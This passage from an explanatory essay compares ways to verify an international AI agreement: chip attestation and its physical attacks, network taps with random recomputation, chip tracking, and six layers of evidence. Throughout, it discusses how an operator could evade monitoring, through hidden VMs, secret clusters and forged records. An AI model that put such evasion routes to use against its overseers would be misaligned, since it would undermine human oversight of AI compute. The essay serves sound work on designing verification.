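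Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is exactly the threat secure enclaves are supposed to protect against. The makers' protections still help against other tenants, hackers and a curious administrator, but not against a determined owner. For that case, Intel offers only the general advice that relying parties should understand the physical protection of the platforms they trust.

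By early December 2026, neither Intel nor AMD appeared to have brought physical attacks into scope for its server processors, though both had made smaller changes. Intel recommends an optional memory-integrity mode on its newer processors as extra protection against one class of physical attack. In December 2025, AMD released firmware fixes for a different problem that requires physical access, but its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* still places that problem outside the threat model. In November 2026, AMD announced chips designed to resist sophisticated physical attacks, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*, but they belong to its Versal line, not to the server processors that produce SEV-SNP reports.

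### Protecting a machine from its owner

If the chip's built-in protections aren't enough, someone else has to protect it, but the proposed defences work much better against an intruder than against the owner.

The simplest defence is to guard the site. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes armed guards, biometric locks and constant surveillance at Google's data centres. An outsider would need to get equipment past these and install it on a running server, probably with help from several people who might reveal the plan. But the guards in the invented data centre work for the operator, so the foreign agency would need guards who answer to someone else, or cameras whose recordings the operator can't edit.

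Tamper-evident enclosures and seals need fewer people on site. They show visible signs if someone opens a server, though they don't prevent it. Somebody the agency trusts has to check for those signs, and Baker and colleagues suggest routinely inspecting a random sample. With only two servers and a node, inspectors could check everything. A longer-term idea is a chip that regenerates its key from tiny physical variations in the silicon instead of storing it. Probing the chip tends to destroy those variations. One project to build such a signing chip is a four-year research programme.

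Another defence is to require evidence from independent hardware makers, as Apple now does for some components. Gloria Z doubts that rival states could rely only on makers from one country, and this is a problem because Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American. Using different makers also helps little if the same operator can open both machines, since researchers have attacked both Intel's and AMD's processors. Two central nodes would be safer if they had different owners and were in different countries, as well as having different processors.

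Adding nodes makes a verdict more reliable but puts secrets at greater risk, just as repeating an audit on several makers' TEEs does. The parties could limit this risk by giving the extra nodes only the evidence they need, such as model hashes and device reports.

Short key lifetimes limit the damage from a single theft. If a chip's certificate lasted a week, a key stolen on Monday would be useless by the following Monday. The GPU certificates described earlier last far longer. The closest existing mechanism is part of Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements, where resetting a machine gives it a new identifier, so signed statements about the old one no longer match. This helps after a break-in, but an owner who keeps the machine could steal the new key too.

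A registry of known machines, such as Proof of Cloud's, stops somebody from buying a server, extracting its key at home and posing as part of a trusted data centre. Several blockchain networks that had relied on attestation faced this problem after the 2025 attacks. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* found that every network that published a response already had extra controls on who could join or added them, and that none was willing to admit somebody on the basis of a valid quote alone. The essay also notes that the tools for Intel's endorsements hadn't yet shipped and that nobody had announced an equivalent for AMD.

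A registry doesn't show whether the owner of a registered machine has opened it. The foreign agency has to rely on guards and inspections to find that out, and the other defences are useful additions.

### Building an agreement on protected chips

Researchers disagree about whether two rival governments should base an AI agreement on attestation. Gloria Z argues for doing so in work for a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies catastrophic risks from AI. The work doesn't necessarily represent MIRI's views.

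The plan builds on private AI services that Apple, Google, WhatsApp and the start-up Tinfoil already run in confidential VMs. A user's device checks a server's attestation before sending data, and an auditor could make the same check. The measured software would also have to implement the agreement's rules, such as passing every request through safety filters and regularly adding a summary of its work to a tamper-evident log. If every chip in the data centre attested to this software, the auditor could check compliance without reading anyone's conversations.

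Installation would be cheap where chips already support confidential computing, though it would cause the slowdown described earlier. Customers who want privacy also give companies a reason to pay for much of the development. But Gloria Z warns that a company gains little from defending against a hostile state, so commercial demand won't solve the whole problem.

The two governments would still have to trust the makers, their keys and the physical condition of each chip. Gloria Z thinks the biggest problem is that hardware is hard to audit, and hopes that open chip designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, which outsiders can inspect, will help. Some of these designs are already in commercial products, but an open design doesn't prove that a factory followed it.

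Baker and colleagues are more pessimistic about chips now in use. They cite 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. Gloria Z argues that an approach with many vulnerabilities isn't hopeless, because complex systems always have bugs and researchers can keep fixing them. That is reasonable for firmware, but makers usually can't repair a flaw in the silicon after manufacture. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

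### Doing without mutually trusted chips

The rival plan assumes that two hostile states will never agree to trust the same complex chip. In one experiment, researchers hid a malicious change in a chip without adding any circuits or altering its layout, which made it nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control specialists have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

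Instead of asking the AI chips what they did, the agency records what goes in and out of them and later has some of the work repeated:

1. The operator groups its servers into units that can communicate with the outside only over monitored cables.
2. A network tap, a simple device attached to each cable, hashes the traffic and sends the agency only the hashes. The operator stores the traffic itself.
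3. The agency later picks some of the hashes at random, and the operator must supply the matching data to a secure room on its own site.
4. Computers in the room check the data against the hashes and rerun the declared work, such as generating an answer with the declared model.
5. Only a short result in an agreed format leaves the room.

Each side brings its own computers to the room and compares its results with the other's. The operator also needs to know that the agency's tap isn't leaking secrets, so a passive optical splitter sends the operator a copy of everything the tap transmits. The operator computes the same hashes and compares them with the copy. Both sides only have to inspect simple parts with no programmable logic, such as splitters and one-way links.

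Random sampling keeps the amount of recomputation manageable. If a fraction p of the declared jobs is false and the agency checks n jobs at random, the chance of finding at least one false job is

`1 - (1 - p)^n`

as long as each check is reliable. With 300 checks, the agency has a 95% chance of detecting cheating in 1% of jobs. For 0.1% of jobs, it needs about 3,000 checks. These numbers don't grow with the size of the data centre, so a large operator needs hardly more checking than a small one. A state that wants to keep its cheating secret also has to avoid detection every time, whereas the agency needs to catch it only once.

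Supporters of this plan want the equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to take weeks or months to install. These are targets for a draft design, and nobody has built the whole system yet. Monitoring training would cost more than monitoring answers to users. Chips exchange far more data during training, so the agency would have to tap much faster connections or put a whole training cluster inside one monitored unit.

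The plan also depends on each government trusting its own computers, guarding the equipment and making sure that no data bypasses the taps, for example by radio or through the power lines. Repeated work has to give the same result too. A language model's arithmetic can vary with the number of requests it handles together, so the operator has to record details like this number. Otherwise a mismatch could make an honest operator look like a cheat, or a cheat could blame a mismatch on the arithmetic.

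| | Protected chips | Taps and recomputation |
|---|---|---|
| Where the evidence comes from | signed reports from the operator's chips | hashed traffic and repeated work |
| What the operator installs | measured software, if its chips support attestation | taps, shielding and a secure room with separate computers |
| What each government must trust | the makers, their keys and the chips' physical condition | its own computers and the seal around the monitored servers |
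| Hardest unsolved problem | showing that a chip has no hidden flaw | blocking hidden channels and making repeated work match |

The two plans overlap more than this table suggests. Gloria Z also recommends power measurements, network monitoring and recomputation, and Lucid's testbed combines such measurements with attestation. The plans disagree mainly about whether rivals should accept a signature from the operator's chip as evidence. After the attacks of 2025 and 2026, the foreign agency would have good reason not to rely on such a signature without independent control of the site. It could still use the auditor's checker. Each government could run a copy with the hash 3a84 on its own machine in the secure room, and a difference between the two results would reveal a fault or fraud.

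### Undeclared hardware

An operator can hide work on chips it has declared, or it can hide the chips. The two plans have some answers to hidden work. A host could still run a second VM that ignores the rules, and Gloria Z estimates how much even a small share of hidden work could achieve. Suppose an operator has 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10^15 operations per second and secretly uses 1% of them. The hidden work would reach 10^24 operations, the strict threshold in a treaty that MIRI has proposed, after

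`10^24 / (100 × 10^15) = 10^7 seconds`

or about 116 days.

Network taps could reveal secret work if it communicates with the outside. The agency can also run a timed memory challenge, asking a server an unpredictable question about data that should be filling its memory. A server can read its own memory in around 0.1 microseconds, but fetching the data from another server takes one or two microseconds. If the operator has used the space for a secret model and keeps the required data elsewhere, the answer may arrive measurably late.

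None of these checks work on server C in the warehouse. It never receives the node's nonce, it has no tap on its cables, and nobody knows to send it a memory challenge. The agency first has to find it, and supporters of network taps treat finding such servers as a separate and largely political problem.

Baker and colleagues propose tracking AI chips from manufacture to destruction. Inspectors would choose chips at random from the production records and ask their owners to show them. By the same sampling formula, if 1% of the recorded chips had gone to secret sites, a sample of 300 would very probably include at least one of them. The method depends on complete records, so it could miss chips from a secret factory or chips that changed hands before the agreement.

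Baker and colleagues aim to detect the use of thousands of chips over several months, and suggest that owners of small quantities might be exempt from tracking. The hidden work in the calculation above needs only 100 GPUs, which would fit in thirteen servers. An agreement meant to detect work on that scale would therefore need a stricter search than they have in mind.

### Six layers of evidence

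Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, which include both protected chips and network taps. Each layer could in principle handle all the checks an agreement needs, including the search for hidden hardware.

| Layer | Source of evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | the chips' own records of their work | untrusted suppliers and flaws that nobody can repair |
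| Network taps | data passing between chips | the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | power use and other physical measurements | unsolved technical problems and a need for separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | staff who report violations | few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews | staff's answers to inspectors | staff may lie successfully |
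| National intelligence | spying and intercepted communications | other countries can't easily check the findings |

The last three layers need the least new technology, so governments could start with them while researchers test the rest. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until that research makes substantial progress. The human layers also provide evidence that is unavailable from a chip. For example, an engineer at the warehouse may know about server C even though no certificate or cable leads to it.

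Several layers help only if they cover the operator's easiest way to cheat. Baker and colleagues compare this to a weak link, because a rational cheat will choose the violation that inspectors are least likely to detect. Suppose the receipts and taps would catch 99% of violations on declared chips, but the agency has only a 30% chance of finding a hidden cluster. The operator will build the hidden cluster, and raising the 99% to 99.9% won't change its decision. Two more independent ways of finding the cluster, each with a 30% chance of success, would raise the chance of detection to

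`1 - 0.7^3 = 66%`

The methods may be less independent than assumed. If the whistleblower office, the inspectors and the intelligence agency all depend on the same shipping records, one forged record could mislead all three.
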